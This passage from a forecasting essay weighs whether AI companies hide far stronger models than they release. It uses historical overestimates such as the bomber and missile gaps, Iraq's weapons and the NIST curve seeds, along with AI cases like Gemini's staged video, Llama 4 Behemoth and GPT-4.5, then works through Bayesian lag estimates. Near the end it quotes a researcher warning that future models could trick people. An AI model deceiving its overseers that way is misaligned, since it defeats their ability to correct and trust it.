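AI companies therefore meet few of these conditions for whole models but more for particular methods and discoveries. The closest match to the old cases would be an internal model finding a new attack on a widely used cipher. A handful of employees might know about it, no product would reveal it, and the company would have a good security reason to keep it quiet, as IBM did in 1974.

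## Hidden capability that was overestimated or absent

People have also inferred hidden capabilities that turned out to be small or nonexistent. Many of them reasoned much as supporters of the iceberg argument do. They had seen a little, knew that somebody was hiding a lot, and estimated the rest. Some were professionals with access to secret intelligence.

### The bomber gap

One new Soviet heavy bomber, the Bison, appeared at Moscow's May Day parade in 1954. During rehearsals for the 1955 parade, American observers saw as many as ten flying in formation. US officials had expected series production to start only in the third quarter of 1955. According to the National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), they now thought the programme was "substantially more advanced" than they had estimated.

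At that year's Aviation Day display, Soviet pilots flew Bisons past the reviewing stand more than once. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, CIA's history of these estimates, says the same ten aircraft apparently came round in different formations, so observers thought there were at least 20. Some of any air force's planes are always under repair, so 20 in the air suggested up to 40 in all. The Soviet Union probably had only those ten Bisons.

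The count was therefore four times too high. Half of the error came from the staged display and half from a sensible rule about grounded aircraft. The iceberg argument needs a ratio like that rule to estimate the size of the hidden part from the size of the visible part. The rule failed because it was based on normal behaviour, and the Soviets had made a special effort to fly everything they had.

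The forecasts were much further off than the count. In 1954 US intelligence had projected about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 it projected 400 Bisons, plus 300 of a propeller-driven heavy bomber called the Bear. The analysts admitted they lacked the evidence to predict the force's size with confidence. They relied partly on a judgement that Soviet leaders would consider it mandatory to strengthen their ability to attack American nuclear forces, and would have to do so mainly with aircraft.

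The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons, according to the CIA history, and never seems to have been satisfied with them. Even in October 1963, US intelligence put the whole heavy bomber force at about 180 to 205 aircraft, including tankers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63, October 18* (1963). By then, Soviet leaders had long ago decided to concentrate on missiles.

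The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* credits the U-2 spy plane with settling the dispute. U-2s flew over the Soviet Union five times in the summer of 1956, and their photographs disproved an Air Force claim that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bison bombers. But the photographs couldn't show how many bombers the Soviets intended to build, and US estimates of production stayed too high until the end of 1957.

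Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) calls such displays "deterrence on the cheap". They are tempting for a weak country because an enemy who overestimates its strength may be less likely to attack. But the enemy may also build more weapons in response.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said the country had organised mass production of ICBMs. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of studies published by the CIA, Bird and Bird show that the agency's analysts accepted this claim as fact in June of that year.

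The table gives successive American estimates of how many ICBM launchers the Soviets had, or would have, in mid-1961.

| Date of the estimate | Lowest figure from any agency | Highest figure from any agency |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 | 200 |
| Later in 1960 | About 50 | About 200 |
| Summer 1961 | "A few" | 125 |
| September 21, 1961 | 10 | About 50 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 |

All the early figures were far too high, although the missile was real. The analysts' best evidence was that the Soviets kept testing it, and they assumed that a government with a working missile would deploy it in large numbers. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) explains that the missile was powerful and reliable but probably too cumbersome to deploy on a large scale, so Soviet leaders seem to have decided in about 1958 to build only a few and press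 on with a smaller one.

In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the known test range. In June 1961, the CIA (1961) still could not confirm any other launch site, but it believed on "reasonably good evidence" that there were at least two to four operational complexes.

The Air Force's explanation was that American intelligence was missing the evidence. This was possible, since the U-2 had never covered large parts of the Soviet Union. It was also convenient for the Air Force, whose share of the defence budget depended on the size of the Soviet threat. The Army and Navy, which had less to gain from a large Soviet missile force, gave much lower estimates.

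Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, asked American missile contractors what it took to deploy ICBMs, then worked out what a large Soviet programme would look like. Inlow concluded that 500 missiles on the expected schedule could require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. The U-2 could easily have missed a launch site, but it was hard to explain why there was no sign of this other activity.

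The most useful lesson of the missile gap for anyone thinking about AI is that something large leaves traces even when it is hidden, so one can ask how likely it is that all of them would escape notice. For a secret model, the traces might include data centres, electricity use, hiring and employees who talk.

Belief in the missile gap ended because satellites could search much more of the Soviet Union. The first fully successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, American analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBM sites were most likely. They had found three complexes, all still under construction.

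A rough calculation shows why this was strong evidence against a large force. The new complexes seemed to have eight launchers each, so the Air Force's 50 launchers would have needed about six. If six complexes had been spread at random over the likely areas, the chance that all of them were in the unsearched half would have been

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64

or less than 2%. The real chance was somewhat higher, because older sites might have looked different and the Soviets could have chosen places that were hard to photograph. But it was no longer reasonable to explain the lack of evidence by saying that nobody had looked.

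The Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky, an informant, had also reported in the spring that Khrushchev was bluffing. On September 6, the CIA's acting director told the White House that the agency's figure of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high" (Cabell, in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6*). Two weeks later the official estimate fell to between 10 and 25. The United States had been ahead in missiles for some time.

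The same analysts were right about other Soviet missiles. They estimated 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within range of Europe, and the new evidence strongly supported this. Their ICBM forecast also became much better once they had photographs. In September 1961 they predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force predicted about 250, and the actual number was 91.

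### Iraq's missing weapons

American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought it had probably stockpiled 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, then searched the country and found no such stockpile.

The Iraq Survey Group, which carried out the search, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 chemical munitions in Iraq between 2004 and 2011, but these were left over from before 1991.

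The suspicion had been reasonable at first. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than American intelligence had believed. Until 1995, Iraq also denied having made biological weapons. After both experiences, analysts were understandably determined not to be fooled again.

They overcorrected. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about these weapons. Analysts had assumed that Iraq had them and, in effect, required proof that it didn't. They put missing evidence down to Iraq's skill at concealment, and tended to choose the more alarming reading of ambiguous evidence. For example, most agencies thought Iraq wanted some high-strength aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but the tubes were almost certainly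 for ordinary rockets.

The Senate Intelligence Committee had made similar criticisms in 2004, describing analysts who built new judgements on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. The iceberg argument can lead to the same mistake. Someone who infers from a rumour that a secret model exists, then infers from the model that research has been automated, can end up confident in a conclusion that rests entirely on the rumour.

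UN inspectors went back into Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before the war. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. A failed search can be weak evidence if the weapons are well hidden, but it can't be evidence that they exist. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that there are weapons, and each round of inspections would have a 30% chance of finding them if they were there. After one unsuccessful round, the probability should fall to

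(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1) ≈ 86%

After ten independent rounds, the probability should be about 20%. If weapons that escaped the first search were probably somewhere inspectors would never look, the rounds weren't independent and the probability would fall more slowly, but it still shouldn't rise.

Iraq also had trouble proving that it no longer had the weapons, because it had destroyed many of them secretly and hadn't kept records that would satisfy the inspectors. According to the Survey Group, Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to think that Iraq might still have them. So Iraq really was evasive, but not for the reason analysts assumed. Similarly, an AI company that won't discuss its internal models may be protecting a strong one, or may want rivals and investors to wonder whether it has one.

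### The NSA's unexplained numbers

Iraq's accusers had seen real weapons there before, but the main evidence of a hidden capability in some widely used cryptographic standards was a set of numbers that nobody could explain.

Much of the web's security relies on elliptic curves, which in cryptography are equations such as

y² = x³ + ax + b (mod p)

Some curves are weak, so it matters who chooses the coefficients. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of curves with seeds supplied by the NSA. Anyone can run a seed through a hash function, which scrambles it unpredictably, and check that the result determines the coefficient b. The NSA therefore couldn't choose b directly, but it could have tried a huge number of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only the agency knew about.

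The NSA gave no explanation for the seeds. The best available story was that an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgotten the wording (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). Some people suspected a backdoor instead. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) points out that they had some reason to, because the NSA did put one in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

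In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an unreleased research version of Claude, without mentioning the joke. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that it found the answer in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that the programmer had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda confirmed this by writing a separate program that reproduces the seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd that the generator produced after it was started at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997.

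This makes a deliberate backdoor very unlikely. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weak curve, but it needed about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds to choose from. Suppose the NSA had been free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves from that starting point. That gives

63 million seconds × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2³⁰

possible choices, about a trillion times too few. One detail is still unexplained. The generator produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda hasn't found out why it skipped the others. The allowance of 16 curves is meant to cover this generously.

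Most specialists already trusted the curves. Valsorda cites a 2015 argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that everyone else had missed for so long. The suspicion survived mainly among non-specialists, who took the lack of an explanation as a sign of guilt. The explanation was mundane, and the people involved had apparently forgotten or misremembered it.

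In this story, it was Anthropic that had some hidden capability. People had looked for the origin of the seeds for years, and Valsorda had offered a bounty for it in 2023, but an unreleased model found it first. That doesn't show how far ahead the model was, because many of the human searchers had assumed the seeds were hashes of joke phrases. Someone who asked a public model without making that assumption might have got the same answer.

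### Google's Gemini video

AI companies have also staged displays. On December 6, 2023, Google introduced its Gemini models with a six-minute video in which a person draws a duck, moves cups and makes hand gestures while Gemini seems to watch and comment aloud in real time.

Google's staff had actually given Gemini still images and typed prompts, as Bloomberg reported the next day. Google had explained some of this in a blog post for developers. In the video, Gemini seems to recognise rock, paper, scissors just from watching someone's hand, but the prompt in the blog post contains three pictures of the hand and a hint that it is a game. A note under the video said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers.

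As with the ten Bisons, the parts were real, but Google arranged them in a way that gave a false impression. Gemini could interpret pictures and answer questions about them, but it couldn't follow live video and hold a conversation about it. Because the video exaggerated what the system could do, someone who believed that companies always show less than they have would have wrongly concluded that Google had something even better in private.

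Google did build the product later. In December 2024 it gave developers a live version of Gemini 2.0 that could take in video and speech and answer aloud, and in 2025 it added similar features to its phone app. The video was therefore a fairly good forecast of what Gemini could do a year later, though Google had presented it as showing what Gemini could already do.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models and announced a third, Behemoth, that was still in training. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Meta said Behemoth already beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several mathematics and science tests.

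The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed Behemoth's release to the autumn or later. Meta's engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and some staff doubted that it improved enough on earlier models to justify releasing it. In July The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results, and that senior staff had discussed abandoning it. Meta has since moved on to other models and appears never to have released it.

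Meta withheld its largest model, Behemoth, because it was disappointing. An outsider who didn't know the reason could have made a good case that Meta had a hidden lead. Behemoth was enormous, it had good published scores, and Meta had used it to help train the smaller models. The existence claim may still have been true of Meta, since Behemoth was probably better in some ways than the Llama models on offer, but Behemoth didn't put Meta ahead of anyone else's public models.

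The published scores don't contradict the reports of poor results, because Meta had chosen which tests to announce. Around the same time, it submitted a conversation-tuned version of its smaller Maverick model to LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That version came second, but the model Meta released came 32nd when the site tested it.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a harder case, because the model was good but fell well short of expectations. Many people expected GPT-4's successor to improve on it as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Through 2024, OpenAI was working on a much larger model codenamed Orion, which it later released as GPT-4.5. In November, The Information reported that employees who had tested Orion thought the improvement was smaller than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In December, The Wall Street Journal reported that training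 had been slow, expensive and disappointing.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. It charged developers 30 times as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o, and told them not to expect record benchmark scores. Smaller models trained with more reinforcement learning did better on many tests. GPT-4's successor therefore took so long partly because OpenAI had trouble with pretraining, and people who thought the delay meant it was hiding a great model were wrong.

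However, GPT-4.5 was not a failed experiment. It made up facts noticeably less often than its contemporaries, and nine months after its release it was still among the top five models on LMArena. But it was expensive to run, and *AI in 2025* estimates that companies could get about 30 times as much improvement for their money from later stages of training. Like the first Soviet ICBM, GPT-4.5 worked but was too unwieldy to deploy widely, and OpenAI turned to smaller models.

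### Would anyone have known the difference in advance?

These cases look quite different from GCHQ's cryptography or the F-117 mostly in hindsight. Some of the best comparisons are between cases that looked alike to outsiders at the time.

The NSA was involved in two cryptographic standards that contained unexplained numbers. The odd tables in the Data Encryption Standard reflected knowledge of a powerful secret attack, while the elliptic-curve seeds came from a clock. In both cases, outsiders could inspect every number, and many suspected a backdoor. They could not have worked out from the lack of an explanation that only the tables reflected hidden knowledge.

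In 2024, reporters wrote about two secret OpenAI projects, codenamed Strawberry and Orion. Strawberry became o1 and changed how the whole industry trained models, while Orion became GPT-4.5. Sources described impressive demonstrations of Strawberry and disappointing tests of Orion. These reported results were a better guide to how the projects would turn out than their secrecy was.

Boasting is not a reliable sign that a hidden capability is overestimated or absent. Although GCHQ and the Air Force kept quiet about their leads while Khrushchev, Google and Meta advertised theirs, OpenAI also boasted in September 2026 that it had solved more than 100 open mathematical problems, and it published the proofs within weeks. Iraq truthfully denied having weapons. These cases differ in whether outsiders could check the claim, which is also the condition on which Grossman's disclosure theorem depends.

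A clearer difference is that Flyorov noticed a change that needed explaining, because journals had stopped publishing the kind of fission research they used to publish. American analysts in 1960 had never seen a deployed Soviet ICBM, so not seeing launch sites was just what they would expect if the Soviets had hardly any.

### Why neither list gives a base rate

Counting the cases on each side doesn't give the probability that a secret AI project is far ahead, because only cases that became known and seemed interesting get listed.

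The list of false alarms leaves out every wrong suspicion that nobody can disprove, much as the list of secret leads leaves out every secret still being kept. Before October 2026, nobody could have confidently put the NSA's seeds on either list.

Both lists also leave out the dull cases, which are probably the most common. A company trains a model, tests it for two months and releases it, and it is about as good as everyone expected. Another company has no secret project, and nobody suspects it of having one. A base rate has to include these cases even though historians don't write about them.

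Suppose that N₁ secret projects are far ahead of public knowledge and N₂ are not, and that a fraction f₁ of the first group and f₂ of the second become famous. The ratio between the lengths of the two lists is then

(N₁ × f₁) / (N₂ × f₂)

If 100 secret projects are far ahead and 900 are not, and one in ten of the first group and one in 90 of the second become famous, there are ten famous projects of each kind. There are also ten of each if both groups have 500 projects and one in 50 becomes famous. But the probability that a secret project is far ahead is 10% in the first case and 50% in the second. Finding more famous projects wouldn't help us estimate this probability, because nobody knows f₁ or f₂, the fractions of the two groups that become famous.

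Even a complete history of military secrets might not apply to AI companies, which have different reasons for secrecy and different chances of keeping their secrets. A proper base rate would need a list that someone drew up before knowing the outcomes, such as every large model that the leading companies began training in a given year. The companies have the records to make such a list, including of the models they abandoned, but none has published one.

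## How a forecaster should weigh the argument

Without a base rate, a forecaster has to build an estimate from assumptions, and should state each one as a number that evidence can change. There are four steps:

1. Find out whether the question resolves when a capability exists, when somebody announces it, or when customers can use it.
2. Estimate the release lag as several possible lengths, with a probability for each.
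3. Convert each lag into a capability gap, using the current speed of progress.
4. Update the probabilities as evidence arrives.

### What the question resolves on

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI's arrival as when someone develops a system that can pass a demanding conversation test, in which human judges try hard to tell the AI from well-informed people. A secret system would count from the day it could pass, even if outsiders only learned about it a year later.

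Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus a similar question, but this one resolves when the system is announced. A copy on the prediction market Manifold, under the same title, gives the full rules. The question resolves to the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report describes the system and what it can do. A "confident credible statement" by the developers is enough, so a company could settle the question without letting anyone use the model.

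Another Manifold market, *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, counts only systems that customers outside the company can use, so a secret model doesn't count until it is released. The rules don't specify how many customers are needed, so people could dispute whether a limited release like that of Claude Mythos Preview counts.

In December 2024 the best published score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 2%. OpenAI then announced o3, which raised the best score to 24%, according to Epoch AI, but customers couldn't use o3 for another 117 days. A forecaster should therefore have given very different forecasts for January 2025 depending on whether the question counted announced results or only released models.

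A lag between a capability's existence and its release matters more when the forecast covers a shorter period. If a forecaster thinks a capability is equally likely to arrive in any month of the next ten years, a three-month lag changes the probability of meeting a given deadline by only 2.5 percentage points (3/120). If they think it is equally likely to arrive in any month of the next two years, the same lag changes it by 12.5 points (3/24). Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave median dates for AGI that ranged from 2034 to 2060, so a hidden lead of a few months would hardly have affected their answers.

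Forecasts on release questions also need to include some probability that the company never releases the model. Mills reported that employees were debating whether to release future frontier models at all. On existence questions, the judges may not know the answer at the deadline. If a question closes at the end of 2027 and a company reveals in March 2028 that it had the system in November 2027, anyone who resolved the question on time probably got it wrong.

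A forecaster who believes companies are secretive should therefore raise their forecast of what exists and lower their forecast of what companies will announce. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking tasks, was 62%, but the best score companies reported was 82%. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. Many of them had overestimated how much companies would hide, because they thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that would attract scrutiny.

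### From a lag to a gap

The second step uses the release lag, L, which is the number of months since the best private model first matched today's best public model. The table shows one possible set of starting probabilities. The last column is 2^(L/D), where D is METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Release lag | Probability | Capability gap in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 60% | Under 1.8 times |
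| 3 to 9 months | 30% | 1.8 to 5.7 times |
| Over 9 months | 10% | Over 5.7 times |

The main reasons to put most of the probability on the first row are competition and the short delays of ordinary releases. The second row covers o3, the Mythos case and the AI Futures Project's guess of three to nine months. The third row allows for another case like o1, or for a company that has decided to withhold its best model.

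Putting 95% on the first row just because it seems the most likely would be a mistake. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answers to questions about AI's future. On one question, about how AI would rank in programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them, even though anyone could have given a range from 0 to 100. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, and people have even less data on release lags.

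The forecaster should convert each possible lag to a gap before averaging, because each extra month multiplies the gap. If typical lags in the three rows are 1.5, 6 and 12 months, the average lag is 3.9 months, which gives a gap of 2.1 times. Converting each lag first gives an average gap of 2.8 times. More than a third of that average comes from the 10% chance of a long lag, so a forecast that ignores unlikely long lags will be too low on average, even if it is usually about right.

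The speed of progress also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of a speed-up on three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth came from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A six-month lag may therefore mean a larger gap in mathematics than in work that is harder to check.

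### Why a constant lag is already in the trend

Many people who accept the iceberg argument conclude that public AI will improve faster than its trend suggests. If the lag is constant, this is wrong. Let C(t) again be the time horizon of the best private model, and P(t) that of the best public one. If private models double every D months, then

log₂ C(t) = a + t/D

log₂ P(t) = log₂ C(t − L) = (a − L/D) + t/D

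where a is the starting level. The lag L moves the public line down by L/D doublings but leaves its slope at 1/D. Someone who extends the public line has already allowed for the hidden models, without needing to know how good they are.

For example, Kinniment and colleagues put the longest public time horizon at about 27 hours in November 2026. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so the trend implies about 270 hours for public models in November 2027. A forecaster who believes companies are six months ahead might multiply this by 3.2, for six more months of growth, and predict 860 hours. But the models that put the companies ahead are the ones they will release over the next six months, which the trend already includes. Multiplying by 3.2 counts those models twice, so the forecast reaches 860 hours six months too early.

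The higher figure would be right for a question about what companies will have in private in November 2027. So the same belief about hidden models should change a forecast of what exists by a factor of 3.2, but should not change a forecast of what is released.

### When the lag changes

If the lag changes over time, the public trend does have a different slope from the private one. The public model is then P(t) = C(t − L(t)). Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

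public speed = private speed × (1 − L′(t))

where L′(t) is the number of months by which the lag grows each month. (The private speed here is the speed at the time when companies built the models now coming out.)

Suppose the lag fell from seven months to 2.5 over two years. Then L′ is −4.5/24, or about −0.19. The public received 28.5 months of private progress in 24 months, so public progress looks about 19% faster than private progress.

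When companies release models sooner after building them, the public trend overstates the speed of private progress, which is a reason to predict slower progress, not faster. If the lag had been shrinking at this rate while the public time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the private one was doubling only every 4.3 months. The lag also can't shrink forever, because no company can release a model before building it. Once it stopped shrinking, the public time horizon would grow about sevenfold in the next year instead of the tenfold that the old trend predicts.

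A shrinking lag can't explain most of the recent acceleration, though. For public doubling times to fall from seven months to 3.6 with no change in private progress, the lag would have to shrink by 0.94 months every month. Even a seven-month lag would disappear in seven and a half months. Epoch AI's explanation, based on reasoning models, fits much better. On the three measures that sped up, these models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI also checked that this wasn't just an effect of more frequent releases, for instance by drawing straight lines between record-setting models instead of counting each release.

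If the lag grew from 2.5 months back to seven over two years, public progress would look about 19% slower than private progress. In the extreme case, every company stops releasing better models, so the lag grows by a month every month (L′ = 1) and public progress stops. Many people would probably conclude that AI had hit a wall, even though the companies had only stopped selling their best models.

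A slowdown in public scores could therefore reflect either slower progress or a longer release lag, and the forecaster needs evidence that doesn't depend on releases, such as the loss measured on unreleased base models. An acceleration in public scores is easier to interpret. nostalgebraist found that Anthropic's public scores rose faster in late 2025, which could hardly have happened if the company had been adding much to its release lag at the time.

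### Updating on the insiders' alarm

The next step is to update the starting probabilities on evidence, such as the alarm that more than two dozen insiders raised in the Axios report. The size of the update depends on how likely such a report would be at each length of lag. The likelihoods in this table are illustrative.

| Release lag | Starting probability | Chance of such a report | Product | Updated probability |
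|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 60% | 0.3 | 0.18 | 41% |
| 3 to 9 months | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 41% |
| Over 9 months | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 | 18% |

Each updated probability is the product in that row divided by the sum of the products, 0.44.

The chance in the first row is as high as 0.3 because people can be alarmed about a model that is only slightly ahead. Much of what the sources described was about control. One researcher warned that models smarter than people will "be able to trick us successfully", referring to models companies might build next. Mills also quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. A company can develop models very quickly and still release each one within weeks.

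The last probability is below 1 because the press might not learn of a large lead. Buck notes that AI companies keep some information from their own staff, so a small team could have a much better model that few colleagues know about.

The size claim requires a lag of over 3.6 months at the current pace. If the probability in the middle row is spread evenly, the report raises the chance of such a lag from 37% to 55%. An iceberg's ratio of 9.5 would require a lag of nearly a year, which is still less than 18% likely. So someone can reasonably take the insiders seriously, think it more likely than not that the best private model has over twice the public time horizon, and still doubt that the ratio is anywhere near an iceberg's.

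The result depends on the starting probabilities. Swapping the first two, so that a lag under three months has a 30% chance and a lag of three to nine months has a 60% chance, makes the probabilities after the report 17%, 68% and 15%. The chance of more than a twofold gap is then 76%. But the chance of a very long lag hardly changes, because the report is almost as likely with a six-month lag as with a twelve-month one.

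### Two dozen colleagues are not two dozen witnesses

The calculation treats the Axios article as one piece of evidence. A forecaster who applied the likelihoods once for each of 24 sources would end up 99.7% sure that the lag is over nine months. That can't be right, since a few more conversations at the same two companies would then have settled the question.

Multiplying likelihoods is valid only if the sources' errors are independent. These sources were familiar with the same internal debates, and many had probably seen the same demonstrations, read the same messages and talked to one another. If one misjudged a model, others probably did too. Some worked outside OpenAI and Anthropic, so part of what they knew was presumably second-hand. Staff at the two companies also gossip with each other, so even agreement between them isn't fully independent evidence.

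A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If n sources have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. With 24 sources and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.9. Counting the report as two independent witnesses gives 24%, 48% and 28% for the three lags, instead of 41%, 41% and 18%. At that correlation, another hundred sources from the same companies would add almost nothing, since the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.

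Different kinds of evidence can also be double-counted. The Axios article cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a display of the unreleased models' power. If employees were alarmed partly because of the proof, a forecaster who updates fully on both the proof and the alarm counts the proof twice.

A better second source would be someone whose mistakes have different causes from the first source's. An outside tester with access to the model could be wrong because they chose poor tasks, but not because of rumors inside the company.

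### Which outside signs separate a large gap from a small one

A sign is useful if it is much more likely when the gap is large than when it is small. The ratios below are rough judgements, and their ranking matters more than their exact values.

| Sign | How many times likelier with a lag over 9 months than under 3 | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An outside test puts a private model far ahead of the best public one | 20 | Few tasks; the company may block details |
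| The company publishes a much lower loss for an unreleased model | 4 | It leaves out later training |
| An unreleased model produces a remarkable result that anyone can check | 3 | The company chose which success to show |
| The company has more computing capacity than its customers seem to need | 1.5 | It may be serving more customers than outsiders think |
| The company hires many researchers | 1.2 | It may be trying to catch up |
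| An anonymous rumour describes a breakthrough | 1.1 | Failed projects attract rumours too |

An outside test comes first because it is the only sign that compares the two models directly. Ideally, the tester should give both models the same tasks, tools and budget. The main weakness of such a test is that it depends on the company's consent, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic showed. But METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers could see roughly what was missing.

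Loss ranks second because a company can measure it on the same text for its unreleased and released models. Mowshowitz argues that it doesn't matter much at first if figures aren't comparable between companies, because the most useful information is how loss changes within one company's family of models. A low loss is stronger evidence of a large gap than a high loss is of a small gap, as o3 showed.

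Unlike loss, a checkable result proves that a model did something. It ranks lower as evidence because even a small lead in capability can be enough to complete a proof.

The last three signs are weak because companies with small leads produce them too. A company that has just raised a lot of money will buy chips, hire people and attract gossip, whether or not it has an unusually good model. Even if the three signs were independent, together they would only double the odds of a long lag over a short one. Heavy hiring could be evidence against a long lag, since a company with very capable research agents might need fewer new researchers.

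The Axios report has a ratio of 2.7 (0.8/0.3), which puts it close to a checkable result on this scale and far above an ordinary rumour. It had many sources, and the two companies had a chance to reply.

### How good insiders' forecasts have been

Insiders often predict what AI will soon do, and people have begun to score those forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with what different groups had expected. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

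The leaders' record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Four of the five forecasts it had settled by September had missed, including Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The only correct forecast was of an olympiad gold medal.

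The two records conflict less than they seem to. In the ledger, a forecast that comes true six months late counts as a miss, while Todd allows for the delay. The ledger also covers the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and its sample of five is tiny. Both records suggest that leaders tend to name dates that are too early. Todd's is the better guide to how much to correct those dates, because it compares several groups over the same period.

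Outsiders look better in Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey. For the end of 2025, the median forecast on FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks on which 1 represents human experts, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). But most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030, so they were not typical outsiders.

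Companies hiding their progress does not explain most of the slower forecasters' error, because they were off by three years or more, which is longer than any plausible release lag. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026, more than three years early. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over 1,000 expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a mathematics problem like the million-dollar Millennium problems. An OpenAI model solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early.

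Todd gives two other reasons for underestimating the pace of AI progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd put many of the forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards, without any secret information.

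Revenue is even clearer evidence that people can underestimate AI even when no models are hidden. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. That money came from products that anyone could buy. Outsiders' underestimates are therefore a good reason to take the recent public trend seriously, but not a reason to add a hidden lead to the forecast.

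These records are only partly relevant to judging the insiders in the Axios report, because describing an existing model is easier than predicting a future one. But insiders misjudge existing models too. Buck recalls that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who worked on it, and that DeepSeek's V3 was much better than most employees of American AI companies seem to have expected. A forecaster should place a fair amount of trust in insiders on whether a better model exists and less on how far ahead of competitors it is. For future developments, the forecaster should multiply the time insiders predict by one to three.

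### What should lower belief in a large gap

If no insiders had raised an alarm, the same likelihoods would have given a 75% chance of a lag under three months and a 4% chance of a lag of more than nine months.

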